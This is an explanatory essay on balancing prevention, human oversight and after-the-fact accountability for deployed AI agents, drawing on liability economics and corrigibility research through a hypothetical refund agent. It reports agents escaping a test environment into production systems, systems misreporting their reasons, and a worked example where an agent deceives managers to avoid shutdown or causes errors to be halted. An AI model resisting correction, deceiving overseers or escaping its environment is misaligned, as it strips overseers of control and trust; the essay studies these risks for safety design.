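# Prevention, human oversight and accountability after the fact for deployed AI systems

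## What prevention, human oversight and accountability after the fact each do

An AI agent is an AI system that works toward a goal by using software tools to read records, send messages, move money or delete files, usually without asking a person at each step. The developer is the organisation that builds the underlying model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use. They can try to keep the agent from doing harm at three points. Preventive safety lowers the chance of a harmful act before it happens, through measures such as training, testing and limits on access. Human oversight is a person's ability to monitor the system while it runs and to stop, override or reverse what it does. Post-hoc accountability begins after the system has acted, when someone establishes what happened, whether it broke a rule and who answers for it, and attaches consequences.

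Few deployers have the resources for as much prevention, human oversight and accountability as they would like. Prevention uses resources on every decision, including the great majority that would have gone well anyway, while an investigation uses them only when a decision appears to have gone wrong. This makes it attractive to rely on accountability by letting the system act, keeping good records and fixing whatever goes wrong. Most of the practical choices depend on how far a deployer can safely do this.

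### A refund agent

A hypothetical company's AI customer-service agent decides 10,000 refund requests a day, averaging $50 each and totaling about $500,000. It gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, or ten a day, worth about $500 in total if those requests are of average size. The agent can err by paying a refund the company doesn't owe or by refusing one it does. When it wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears the loss and may never complain.

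The agent can also read all customer records and permanently delete accounts. The $50 average doesn't apply to either power. Nobody can restore an account deleted by mistake, or undo the disclosure of a record once a stranger has read it.

### Before, during and after the act

Before launch, the company can examine the agent's code, configuration and permissions, but there is no conduct to examine yet. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with an agent that looks up customer data and sends emails. A scan can find that the email tool keeps no structured log, or that the customer query has no step for a person's approval, but neither finding proves that a violation will follow. Testing produces some conduct to examine before launch, but only a sample. If the refund agent has an independent one in 1,000 chance of error on each request, a trial on 1,000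 typical requests will turn up no errors about 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). A trial also contains only the kinds of request that somebody thought to include. The company never has more power to change things than at this stage. It can retrain the agent, restrict it or not launch it. If it withholds permission to delete accounts, the agent can't delete one even when it wrongly decides to.

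Once the agent is at work, software can check its proposed response to a real request before anything irreversible happens. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program they built that intercepts each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It stopped all 48 attacks in their test set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Those calls were operations such as database queries and file reads, so the false-alarm rate may not carry over to refunds. If it did, a similar gate on the refund agent would raise false alarms on about 120 sound requests a day while trying to catch ten bad ones. Such a gate is a late form of prevention, and human oversight begins when a person reviews a call and decides what to do.

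The person overseeing the agent has little time for each decision. Ten thousand requests a day is one every 8.6 seconds around the clock, and 999 in 1,000 of the agent's decisions are fine. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is not only one of staffing. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems, but such rules draw on models of oversight developed for systems with identifiable points where a person can step in. An agent produces a stream of small actions. Reviewing each one means taking back the work that was delegated, but a person who watches only totals and trends will see some harms after they have built up.

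Baum and colleagues would therefore have the overseer do much of her work before and after the system acts. She sets rules, values and escalation conditions beforehand, steps in when a case meets one of those conditions, and afterwards reads the logs and revises the rules. They count all of this as human oversight. Under the narrower definition used here, the rules she writes in advance are prevention, and her oversight starts when a case is escalated to her. Their argument is philosophical and does not establish how often an overseer would catch a mistake in practice.

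An investigator who arrives later knows how the decision turned out, which nobody knew at the time. She can also combine sources that no one person had together before, such as the agent's log, the payment processor's records and the customer's complaint. The reconstruction can be very detailed. In July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben (2026) recounts in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that Hugging Face afterwards reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Such a reconstruction cannot undo the intrusion, but people can still act on the aftermath and the future by reversing a payment, compensating a customer, disciplining a manager, rewriting a rule or withdrawing the agent.

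Accountability after the fact depends on what evidence people chose to capture beforehand. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) takes this furthest, proposing agents that track who did what, alert people before risky decisions and report their own part in failures. It also warns that advanced systems may misreport their reasons for acting, which is a strong argument against relying only on an agent's account of its own conduct.

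### Corrigibility and value learning

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, change or shutdown by the people responsible for it, and not to obstruct them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* because they expected systems to lack this disposition by default. An agent that maximises some measure of success, U, will usually score higher on U if it keeps maximising it, so it has an incentive to stop anyone from replacing U, even if it understands that its programmers meant something else. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five of their conditions for a shutdown button, although they noted that a simple, less powerful agent is easy to program to stop when someone presses one. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, has since proposed a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version, supported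 by experiments in small simulated worlds and on language models. Christiano (2017), in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, uses the word more broadly, for a system that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Corrigibility is now a stated aim for commercial models. The constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, largely written by Askell and Carlsmith, lists first among its aims that the model should not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI.

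Value learning means having a system infer what people want from evidence, instead of following a fixed, fully written objective. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) motivates it by describing how written objectives fail. One early proposal was to train a program to recognise happy faces and voices, then have a powerful system produce as many of the things it recognises as possible. The most effective way to do that is to manufacture vast numbers of smiling puppets. The refund agent could fail in the same way on a small scale. If its objective is to minimise complaints, it does best by paying everyone who asks. Adding a rule against each bad solution leaves the system searching for the nearest one that no rule forbids. Learning from examples, such as the past decisions of experienced staff, spares the company from writing everything down, but the examples don't cover every case. *Machine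 Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so a system has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

A system that learns values is not necessarily corrigible. Soares imagines one that rates the puppets highly, predicts that further training data would lower the rating, and removes its own learning mechanism to prevent this.

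Both ideas belong to alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and both concern future behaviour. *What is ambitious value learning?* treats value learning as a possible answer to the problem of defining the behaviour people would want, and allows the answer to assume infinite computing power. It doesn't consider any particular deployment or mishap. The focus on the future is partly due to the kind of system the theory was about. Soares and colleagues were thinking of future systems that might disable the off switch or deceive their programmers, and if a system can do that, there may be nobody able to hold an inquiry. Holtman (2019) adds that a corrigible agent can still be dangerous. People can fix a loophole in its objective once they have discovered it, but they may not survive the discovery.

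Accountability presupposes that harm has occurred and that the institutions around the system are still intact. DeBardeleben distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether the model will behave well, from accountability, which concerns what happens when it does not. A model bears no consequences of its own, so only the surrounding institution can provide accountability. Corrigibility matters to both. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) attributes the danger of a system deployed with a wrong objective to its ability to stop people from modifying or disabling it. Learning from incidents also requires corrigibility, because an investigator's findings are of little use if nobody can make the recommended changes to the system.

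### Accountability, auditability and audit

Suppose a customer of the refund company complains that her account has vanished. Accountability exists if someone can establish what the agent did, decide whether that broke a rule, name who answers for it and impose a consequence. The agent and the software around it are auditable if they leave enough trustworthy evidence for others to reconstruct and judge the agent's conduct. In an audit, someone examines the system or its records against a stated standard.

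Nian and colleagues draw much the same distinctions, and hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they break down into five conditions. But auditability does not guarantee accountability, because a company can keep a flawless log that nobody reads, or read it and do nothing. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a similar point about US government agencies. Courts and the public cannot review or sanction a decision they cannot understand or trace to an official, but understanding it is only a precondition of holding anyone to account.

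An auditor who examines a system with poor auditability may be unable to reach a verdict. If the company requires a person to approve every deletion but the log has no field for approvals, she cannot determine whether the agent followed the rule. Nian and colleagues call this result "undecidable", and recording more events in the same format does not resolve it.

### Two meanings of "substitute"

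The claim that auditability can substitute for prevention has a strong and a weak sense. Suppose a company has a person check some refunds before payment, and the number of checks it needs depends on the most harm it will tolerate in a day. It then replaces poor records with excellent ones. In the strong sense, the company no longer needs to check any refunds before payment. In the weak sense, it still needs to check some, but a smaller share than before, because it can find more of the wrong payments afterwards and recover the money.

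Auditability supports prevention when it makes prevention work better. For example, a company might learn from its log that most wrong payments come from one type of request. It could then assign its reviewers to those requests and stop more errors with the same number of checks. It would let fewer errors through than a company that substitutes auditability for prevention and repairs errors later.

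Much of the published case for auditability presents it as a support for prevention. Nian and colleagues answer the objection that blocking bad actions matters more than auditing them by arguing that a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed one still needs a trace, and the blocking software can write the record as it runs. They do not suggest in this reply that a deployer could stop blocking. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) also recommends both prevention and auditability. It borrows from computer security the practice of limiting the damage any component can do, and from experimental science the practice of tying every claim to something others can check. By that standard, a model's own report that it has finished a task is not evidence that it has.

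Better prevention can also reduce the need for review. Caputo argues that many procedures for overseeing officials exist because officials have goals of their own, and that these procedures could shrink if engineers could verify an AI system's alignment with its legal objectives. Nian and colleagues resist the general form of this idea, pointing out that many failures come from changing tools, outside services and human approvals, and that even a perfectly aligned model cannot be audited if the system around it keeps poor records. The two positions are closer than they look, because Caputo's argument applies only to procedures that exist to detect wrong goals, and it depends on verification methods that he describes as nascent. Verifying alignment would not help the refund company discover that a software update had begun to send payments to the wrong accounts.

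### The order of the work

To balance prevention, oversight and accountability for the refund agent, the company would first sort the possible harms, since a wrong $50 payment and a permanent deletion call for different treatment. It would then make sure it can stop or change the agent when it needs to, and plan for gaps in the agent's objective, where a request falls outside every rule and example. Next, it would test whether its overseers can intervene in the time they have. It would keep records from the first day of operation, because nobody can create them later, and have someone audit both the model and its conduct against a stated standard. When something went wrong, it would stop the agent, investigate and act on the findings, which may mean changing the agent, its permissions or the duties of the people who run it.

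## Deciding which harms can be left to correction after the fact

A deployer can let its agent act and correct a harm afterwards if someone can undo the harm, someone would notice it soon, an investigator could trace it to the agent and to whoever answers for the agent, and that person or organisation could pay for it. If any of these conditions fails, the deployer has to prevent the harm or change the deployment so that the condition is met.

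Suppose all ten of the refund agent's daily errors are wrong payments of $50, and the company finds them when it reconciles its accounts every seven days. By then it has wrongly paid out 10 × $50 × 7 = $3,500. Its payment records show who received the money, so it can ask for it back, and it can easily bear the loss if some customers don't return it. If reviewers earning $20 an hour spent two minutes checking each request beforehand, the company would spend about $6,700 a day to save at most $500.

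Permanently deleting an account fails the first question, and good answers to the other three don't help much. The company might notice within a minute, have a perfect log and be able to compensate the customer generously, but the account would still be gone. The company should therefore prevent the agent from deleting accounts on its own, even if the agent has never deleted one wrongly.

Other harms are harder to place.

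| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | When would someone notice? | Can an investigator trace it? | Can the company pay? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong $50 payment | Mostly | Within seven days | Yes | Yes | Correct afterwards |
| Wrongly refused refund | Yes, by paying late | Perhaps never | Only if the log keeps refusals | Yes | Correct afterwards, and review a sample of refusals |
| Fault that misdirects all payments | Partly | Within seven days | Yes | Perhaps not | Limit daily payments and check totals daily |
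| Leaked customer records | No | Perhaps after months | Often not | Depends on how many records | Prevent |
| Deleted account | No | When the customer next logs in | Yes | Yes | Prevent |

Each misdirected payment is no larger than one of the company's usual wrong payments, but there are a thousand times as many. Over seven days they could cost the company up to $3.5 million, compared with $3,500 for its usual errors. When deciding which harms can be left to later correction, the company should consider the worst plausible rate of each harm as well as the usual one. Checking totals daily would reduce the worst-case loss to about $500,000.

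The company can also make a harm easier to undo. If it kept every deleted account in storage for 30 days, it could restore any account whose owner complained within that time. It might then reasonably let the agent delete accounts, although a customer who logs in only twice a year would probably not notice the deletion in time.

When the agent pays out too much, the company loses its own money, so it has good reason to get the balance between prevention and later correction right. Most of the harm from leaking a customer's records falls on the customer, so the company's spending on preventing leaks depends largely on what the law requires.

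### Liability and regulation

The law can make a company protect other people's interests by making it pay for harm afterwards (liability) or by telling it beforehand what it must do (regulation). For example, a regulator might require a person to approve every deletion by an AI system. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four things that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, how likely that party is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

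Liability lets the company decide what precautions to take, which is an advantage when the company understands its risks better than a regulator does. The refund company knows its own software and customers, but it may never have had a serious leak. A regulator that has studied leaks at fifty companies could know much more about how they happen.

A company can escape a lawsuit because its victims don't know who harmed them, because the harm appears years later, or because each victim loses too little to bother. If the refund agent underpays thousands of customers by $3 each, probably none of them will sue. With AI, several organisations may also have contributed to one harmful act. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the company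 that deployed it is a fairly clear target, but the model developer's legal responsibility is unsettled.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation because a trial is needed only if harm occurs, while a regulator has to check everyone, including those who are careful. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can examine conduct in more detail because they do so less often.

Two of Shavell's four determinants, the chance of escaping a lawsuit and the ability to pay, correspond to the sorting questions about tracing and payment. None of the four covers whether the harm can be undone. His analysis treats harm as a sum of money, which is a limitation for deaths, leaked secrets and deleted accounts, which payment does not undo.

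### When a company will pay for a precaution

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models the effect of liability as a minimisation problem. A party that spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)h. But a party with assets y and a chance q of being sued will minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), because it can't pay more than it has and may not be sued.

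The same reasoning gives a condition for a single precaution. Let c be the cost of the precaution, H the harm, A the company's assets and q the chance that someone holds the company to account. The precaution lowers the probability of harm from p₀ to p₁. Without it the company expects to pay p₀ × q × min(H, A). With it, the company expects to pay c + p₁ × q × min(H, A). Writing Δp for p₀ − p₁, the precaution is worth taking for the company if

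q × min(H, A) × Δp ≥ c.

Suppose a leak of the refund company's customer records would do $100 million of harm, and a precaution that costs $600,000 a year would cut the annual probability of a leak from 2% to 1%. The precaution prevents $1 million of expected harm a year, so society gains from it. If the company has ample assets, it will take the precaution only if q is above 0.6. The precaution would save it $800,000 a year in expected payments if q is 0.8, but only $500,000 if q is 0.5.

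Auditability strengthens deterrence mainly by helping customers show that their data came from this company, through this agent. Customers who can show this are more likely to win, and a company that expects them to win has more reason to prevent the leak.

Now suppose the company has only $50 million. Even if q is 1, the precaution saves it 1% of $50 million, or $500,000, so it doesn't take the precaution. It would need assets of at least $60 million to do so. Better records can raise q to 1, but they don't increase what the company can pay.

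Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't afford to pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. The problem affects which activities a company takes on as well as how carefully it carries them out. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would never have to pay most of the damages. By the same logic, a small company might give an AI agent access to far more data than the company could compensate people for losing.

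Courts can offset a low q by awarding damages greater than the harm. With q at 0.5, doubling the damages to $200 million would restore the full $1 million incentive if the company has $200 million to pay. The larger award would not change the incentive for a company with only $50 million, which could not pay the original $100 million either.

The condition assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, which gives it a stronger incentive to be careful. If the law requires the $600,000 precaution, a company that takes it avoids liability altogether. If q is 1, a company with $50 million that doesn't take it expects to pay 2% of $50 million, or $1 million, so it will take the precaution after all. Shavell proves more generally that under negligence, companies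 begin to take proper care before their assets are large enough to cover the harm. In this example, a company with less than $30 million would still not take the precaution. The result also requires a court to be able to tell whether the company took the precaution, which is another reason to keep good records.

The condition doesn't account for the customers a leak would also drive away. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that this kind of market pressure supplements liability for small risks and for accidents with a company's own products, but provides too little discipline for catastrophic accidents of other kinds.

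### Using liability and regulation together

In Shavell's model of using regulation and liability together, the regulator can't observe how much harm each company could do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. A standard suited to the average company is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability corrects some of this by giving companies that could do great harm a reason to exceed the standard.

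In Shavell's numerical example, companies could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. Under regulation alone, the best standard would require each company to spend $86.12 on care. Shavell then adds liability under three sets of assumptions.

| Assets and chance of a lawsuit | Most a company expects to pay per accident | Better if used alone | Best standard when used together | Companies the standard affects |
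|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $72,000 | Liability | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | $45,500 | Liability | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | $30,000 | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the bottom row, liability is so weak that no company spends more than the standard requires, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing. In the top row, companies are richer and more likely to be sued, so the regulator can reduce the required spending by about a fifth. Accountability here partly substitutes for prevention, in the weak sense described earlier. The required spending falls to zero only if every victim sues and every company can pay in full. The dollar figures are invented, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size in any real industry.

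Shavell also considers a regulator who knows more about the risk than companies do. In his example, each accident does an additional $0, $10,000 or $20,000 of harm, and only the regulator knows which. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard is $0, $70 or $81 respectively. Companies that underestimate a danger won't respond to it properly even if they are certain of being sued, so a regulator who knows better has reason to require more.

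The standard does not have to be exact. In the model in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, any minimum within a certain range is equally good, so the regulator can spend less on gathering information. Enforcing a minimum is also cheaper than enforcing the ideal level of care, because the prospect of a lawsuit already motivates some care.

### When nobody knows the legal standard

Shavell's case for joint use depends on companies being short of money or likely to escape a lawsuit. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion while assuming that companies can pay and victims always sue. In their account, a company has to guess how much care a court will require, because under a negligence rule the court decides this only after the accident.

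Extra care then makes an accident less likely, and makes a court less likely to find the company negligent if there is one. When a company can predict the court's decision fairly well, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of being found negligent, so it tends to take too much care. If it can hardly predict the decision at all, extra care has little effect on the verdict, and it tends to take too little.

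A hypothetical company with three levels of care to choose from shows both effects. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Cost to society | Cost to a company that can predict the court well | Cost to one that can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 (100% chance of liability) | 1.5 (60%) |
| Middle | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 (50%) | 1.6 (50%) |
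| High | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 (0%) | 1.94 (40%) |

The middle level is best for society, but the company that can predict the court's decisions well chooses the high level, and the company that can't predict them well chooses the low level.

Now suppose a regulator requires at least $0.5 million of care, at which expected harm is $1.75 million. Suppose also that the unsure company had estimated a 57% chance that a court would require more than this. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, the company now assumes that no court will require less than the regulator, and it raises its other probability estimates in proportion. If it took only the minimum care, it would certainly be liable for an accident, and its total cost would be $2.25 million. Middle care would cost about $2.05 million in total and high care about $2.27 million, so the company chooses middle care, which is twice what the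 regulator requires.

This is why Kolstad and colleagues regard regulation and liability as complements and would set the regulatory minimum below the ideal level of care. The advice applies only where companies would otherwise do too little. If they already do too much for fear of the courts, a minimum makes matters worse. The advice also depends, as Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge, on how a minimum changes companies' beliefs. A company that expected courts to treat compliance as a complete defence would do no more than the minimum.

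Their example of a technology with very uncertain standards was genetic engineering, and AI agents are in a similar position today. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts can find a company negligent even if it did what everyone else in its industry did. In a 1932 case, the owner of a tugboat without a working radio lost, although such radios were not yet common, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. They argue that voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, could influence what courts regard as reasonable. A company can't yet know how much. The European Union proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have defined the duty of care, but abandoned it in early 2025.

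### Harms that money cannot repair

A company that is rich, certain to be sued and sure of the legal standard may still take too little care if its potential victims have a strong reason to protect themselves. *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013) describes an accident that would kill the victim. The injurer could prevent it at a cost of 20, and the victim at a cost of 40. If it happens, the injurer pays damages of 100 to the victim's family.

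Taking care would cost the injurer 20 and the victim 40, and the damages seem large enough to make the injurer do it. But no payment can compensate the victim for her own death, so she has an even stronger reason to take care than he does. Each can avoid the expense if they expect the other to take care. They may settle into a pattern in which the victim always takes care, although it costs her more, or each may rely on the other and neither does.

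If money could have repaired the harm, compensating the victim would have solved the problem. With compensation above 60, her remaining loss would be less than the 40 she would have to spend on the precaution, so she would leave it to the injurer. Where compensation can't do this, a regulator can require the injurer to take care whatever the victim does. D'Antoni and Tabbach also find that higher damages make the better pattern more likely, even if the victim never benefits from them.

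The refund company could behave like the injurer. If it knows that anxious customers keep their own copies of important receipts, it has less reason to protect their accounts. Customers can do much less about a leak of records the company already holds. The argument doesn't apply to victims who can't protect themselves, because nobody is relying on their caution, though they still go uncompensated.

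*The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019) extends the analysis to negligence. When compensation is only partial, preventive regulation can allow courts to hold injurers to a higher and more efficient standard of care. As in the work of Kolstad and colleagues, the best regulatory standard is lower than the one courts apply.

### Insurance, nuclear-style liability and near misses

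Proposals to strengthen liability for AI often begin with compulsory insurance, which directly addresses the shortage of assets. Many companies wouldn't buy enough cover voluntarily, because part of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne themselves. In Shavell's example of a party with $30,000 and a possible liability of $100,000, that part is seven-tenths of the premium for full cover. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, that person expects to pay $1,000. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the fair premium is $5,000, so the person takes more of the risk into account when deciding whether to go ahead at all.

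How insurance affects a company's care depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the refund company has $50 million, must insure against the full $100 million leak and is certain to be held to account. If the insurer can verify the $600,000 precaution, it charges a fair premium of $1 million with the precaution and $2 million without, so the company takes it. If the insurer can't verify the precaution, it charges the same premium either way, and the company, now fully covered, gains nothing from taking it. The company would skip the precaution even if it cost $400,000, a price at which it would have taken it without insurance.

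Auditability can therefore help even a company that is short of assets, because it gives an insurer something to verify. Insurance cannot make up for poor evidence, however, because it provides money for compensation but victims still need records to prove their claims. Insurers base premiums on what they expect to pay out, so if victims succeed only half the time, the precaution saves the company just $500,000 in premiums.

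Shavell finds that when insurers can't observe how careful companies are, it may be better to require companies to own a minimum amount of assets before they take part. This doesn't weaken anyone's incentives, but it excludes some companies whose activity would have been worth the risk. Some precautions reduce the size of the harm instead of its probability, such as limiting how many records an agent can read. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, study precautions of this type and find that it can be best to exclude everyone who couldn't pay for the harm in full.

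People disagree about how well real insurers would monitor AI companies. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, collects cases in which insurers audited their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules, and others in which they underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only superficially and hide information. He thinks insurance could make the developers of the most advanced models more careful, but only if governments intervene. He suggests compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, provided by a specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own jointly. Even a specialised insurer would have very few past losses on which to base its prices. The refund company's routine mistakes would probably be easier to price, since they are frequent and easy to count. Tran reports that insurers have already begun to pilot policies for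 losses from chatbot errors.

D'Antoni and Tabbach identify another weakness of insurance. If the premium doesn't depend on care and money can't repair the harm, insurance lets the injurer stop taking precautions and leave them to the victim. Accidents may then be rare and premiums low, so the arrangement will look successful to an insurer who doesn't count what victims spend on protecting themselves.

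Another model is nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits an American operator's liability for a radiological accident to the most insurance the industry can obtain. This gets victims paid quickly, but Kierans and colleagues note that the damage can exceed the limit. Operators who fail to take adequate security measures are also responsible for harm that third parties cause, and Kierans and colleagues would have AI companies accept a similar responsibility for misuse of their systems.

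The two features have opposite effects on the deterrence condition. Making one organisation answer for the whole chain raises q, because victims no longer have to work out which of several companies was at fault. The cap weakens deterrence as a shortage of assets does, by limiting what a company can lose. If the law limited liability for the $100 million leak to $50 million, even a company with ample assets would save only $500,000 by taking the $600,000 precaution. Kierans and colleagues see the cap as an inducement to adopt rigorous standards, which a federal body would certify. Certification, a form of prevention, would then have to secure much of the precaution that full liability would otherwise have encouraged.

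Charging companies for near misses would also avoid the shortage of assets. Suppose the refund company has a 20% chance each year of exposing its records, and one exposure in ten leads to the $100 million leak. A court or regulator could charge $10 million for every exposure, whether or not anyone took the data. A company with $50 million can pay that. If the precaution halves the chance of an exposure, it saves the company an expected $1 million a year (10% of $10 million), so the company will take the precaution.

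The calculation assumes that every exposure comes to light. A near miss has no victim to complain, and the company may be the only party that knows it happened. If the company expects half of its near misses to stay hidden, the saving falls to $500,000 and the precaution is no longer worthwhile. The charge also gives the company a reason to keep poor records, so it would need to come with reporting duties. Someone would also have to justify the figure of one in ten. D'Antoni and Tabbach consider a related rule, under which a careless injurer pays for the victim's precautions even if no accident occurs. The rule solves their problem in theory, but they doubt that imposing liability where nobody has been harmed would be practical.

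### Harms that appear only in use

The sorting procedure requires somebody to list the harms in advance. Tran argues that this is often impossible with AI. Systems adapt, their data changes and their behaviour depends on the setting, so even a sophisticated classification of risks will miss harms that emerge only once the systems are in use. She concludes that prevention alone is insufficient, and that researchers and governments have neglected what happens after harm occurs, especially when it crosses borders. She looks to strict liability and to shared funds like those that compensate people for vaccine injuries.

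Her argument is persuasive for rules that describe particular mistakes. Before launch, the refund company might forbid the agent to pay the same claim twice but not anticipate that customers will learn to phrase requests so that the agent always approves them. The company can discover this only from its records.

But harms that nobody can foresee are hard to deter too, because a company can't compare the cost of a precaution with the reduction in a risk that hasn't occurred to it. Liability may encourage the company to look harder for dangers, but it mostly provides compensation after harm occurs. A shared fund deters even less if a company's contribution doesn't depend on its conduct. Such a fund would compensate a customer whose records had leaked, but it would give the company no more reason to protect records.

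Some preventive measures also work when nobody has foreseen the cause of a harm. Withholding an agent's permission to delete accounts stops it from deleting them wrongly, whatever the cause. A person then has to delete an account when a customer legitimately asks, but this extra work will usually be worthwhile if nobody can undo the harm. For harms that can be undone, the company could start with low payment limits and few permissions, and extend them as it learns from its records how the agent behaves. It can safely extend them only if it can also withdraw them, or stop the agent altogether, when it finds something unexpected in the records.

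## Making the system accept correction

If the refund agent could keep its old behaviour despite retraining, the company could still discipline a manager or ask for wrongly paid money back, but the agent's decisions the next day would be no better. Accountability after the fact therefore depends on the system being at least somewhat corrigible.

An ordinary refund agent is easy to correct because the company controls the servers, and the agent can't stop anyone from editing its instructions or revoking its access to the payment system. Correction becomes difficult when a system has both the means to interfere and something to gain by interfering. An agent that can edit its own configuration, start other agents or write the reports its supervisor reads has some of the means. Whether it has anything to gain depends on its objective.

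The company can remove much of the agent's means of resisting by keeping the off switch out of its reach. For example, the company could have the payment processor cancel the agent's credentials, which would stop payments whatever the agent did. This works better for stopping an agent than for correcting it, because people who retrain an agent have to judge from its behaviour whether the retraining worked. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, since a more capable system may get round limits that looked secure. They prefer a system with no reason to resist.

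### Five conditions and a broader idea

Soares and colleagues describe four things a corrigible system does. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage. It preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it builds other systems or modifies itself.

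"Corrigibility" studies the problem formally by narrowing it to an agent with a shutdown button. The paper sets five conditions on U, the measure of success that the agent maximises.

| Condition on U | What it would mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The agent shuts down if someone presses the button | It stops paying when a manager orders a halt |
| It has no incentive to prevent the press | It gains nothing by making a bad day look good |
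| It has no incentive to cause the press | It gains nothing by making errors that would get it halted |
| It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | A helper that it starts to clear a backlog halts too |
| Otherwise it pursues its normal goal | It goes on deciding refunds as well as it can |

The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose the agent's ordinary work is worth 10 to it, its managers have a 50% chance of halting it, and its designers give it a score of c for shutting down when they do. If it leaves its managers alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c. Suppose it could mislead them to cut the chance of a halt to 10%, but doing so would reduce the value of its work to 9. Its expected score would then be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is higher if c is below 7.75. If it could instead raise the chance of a halt to 90% with the same reduction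 in value, its expected score would be 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is higher than if it left them alone when c is above 10.25.

A low c therefore rewards the agent for hiding problems, and a high c rewards it for causing them. Soares and colleagues consider the second incentive potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't press its own button might do harm to make people press it. Setting c to 10, the most the agent can get from ordinary work, removes both incentives in this example. Researchers call this approach utility indifference. Carey and Everitt (2023) summarise its gaps in *Human Control*. An indifferent agent may have no reason to maintain equipment that only a shutdown would use, to make sure it receives the right instruction, or to avoid creating agents that don't stop. A later variant deals with the first and last of these gaps but still gives the agent no reason to keep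 people properly informed.

An agent that lost points for deception would still gain from any form of influence the penalty didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

A shutdown button is also of little use to people who don't know when to press it. Christiano's broader notion of corrigibility includes helping people learn when to intervene and clarify what they want. The refund agent would meet the narrow standard for shutdown if it halted on command. To meet Christiano's, it would also have to tell the company, unprompted, that approvals had jumped among customers who used a certain phrase, which is the kind of help an investigator needs at least as much as a shutdown button.

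Christiano expects corrigibility to come from a system that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that it stop when she tells it to. Such a system would not need carefully balanced scores like c. Predicting that preference also takes little knowledge, since a system can be quite wrong about what people value and still predict that they want it to turn off when they press the button and don't want it to lie to them. Christiano argues that an approximately corrigible system will tend to improve, because it can also predict that its overseer would like it to understand her better. He calls this a broad "basin of attraction". He is much less confident in a system that accepts correction only as a means to long-term values it shares with its overseer, because a slight difference in values could turn the two into adversaries.

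According to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, thinks people shouldn't rely on a disposition that a system has learned unless it is simple enough for them to state formally and check, because a system that seems corrigible while it is weak might behave very differently once it is more capable. Christiano doubts that a learned disposition would change in this way, but he concedes that it could fail in situations unlike those in training. His argument is informal, and he offers no experiment. A deployer would be prudent to test the disposition and also keep an external switch.

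### When a machine gains by waiting

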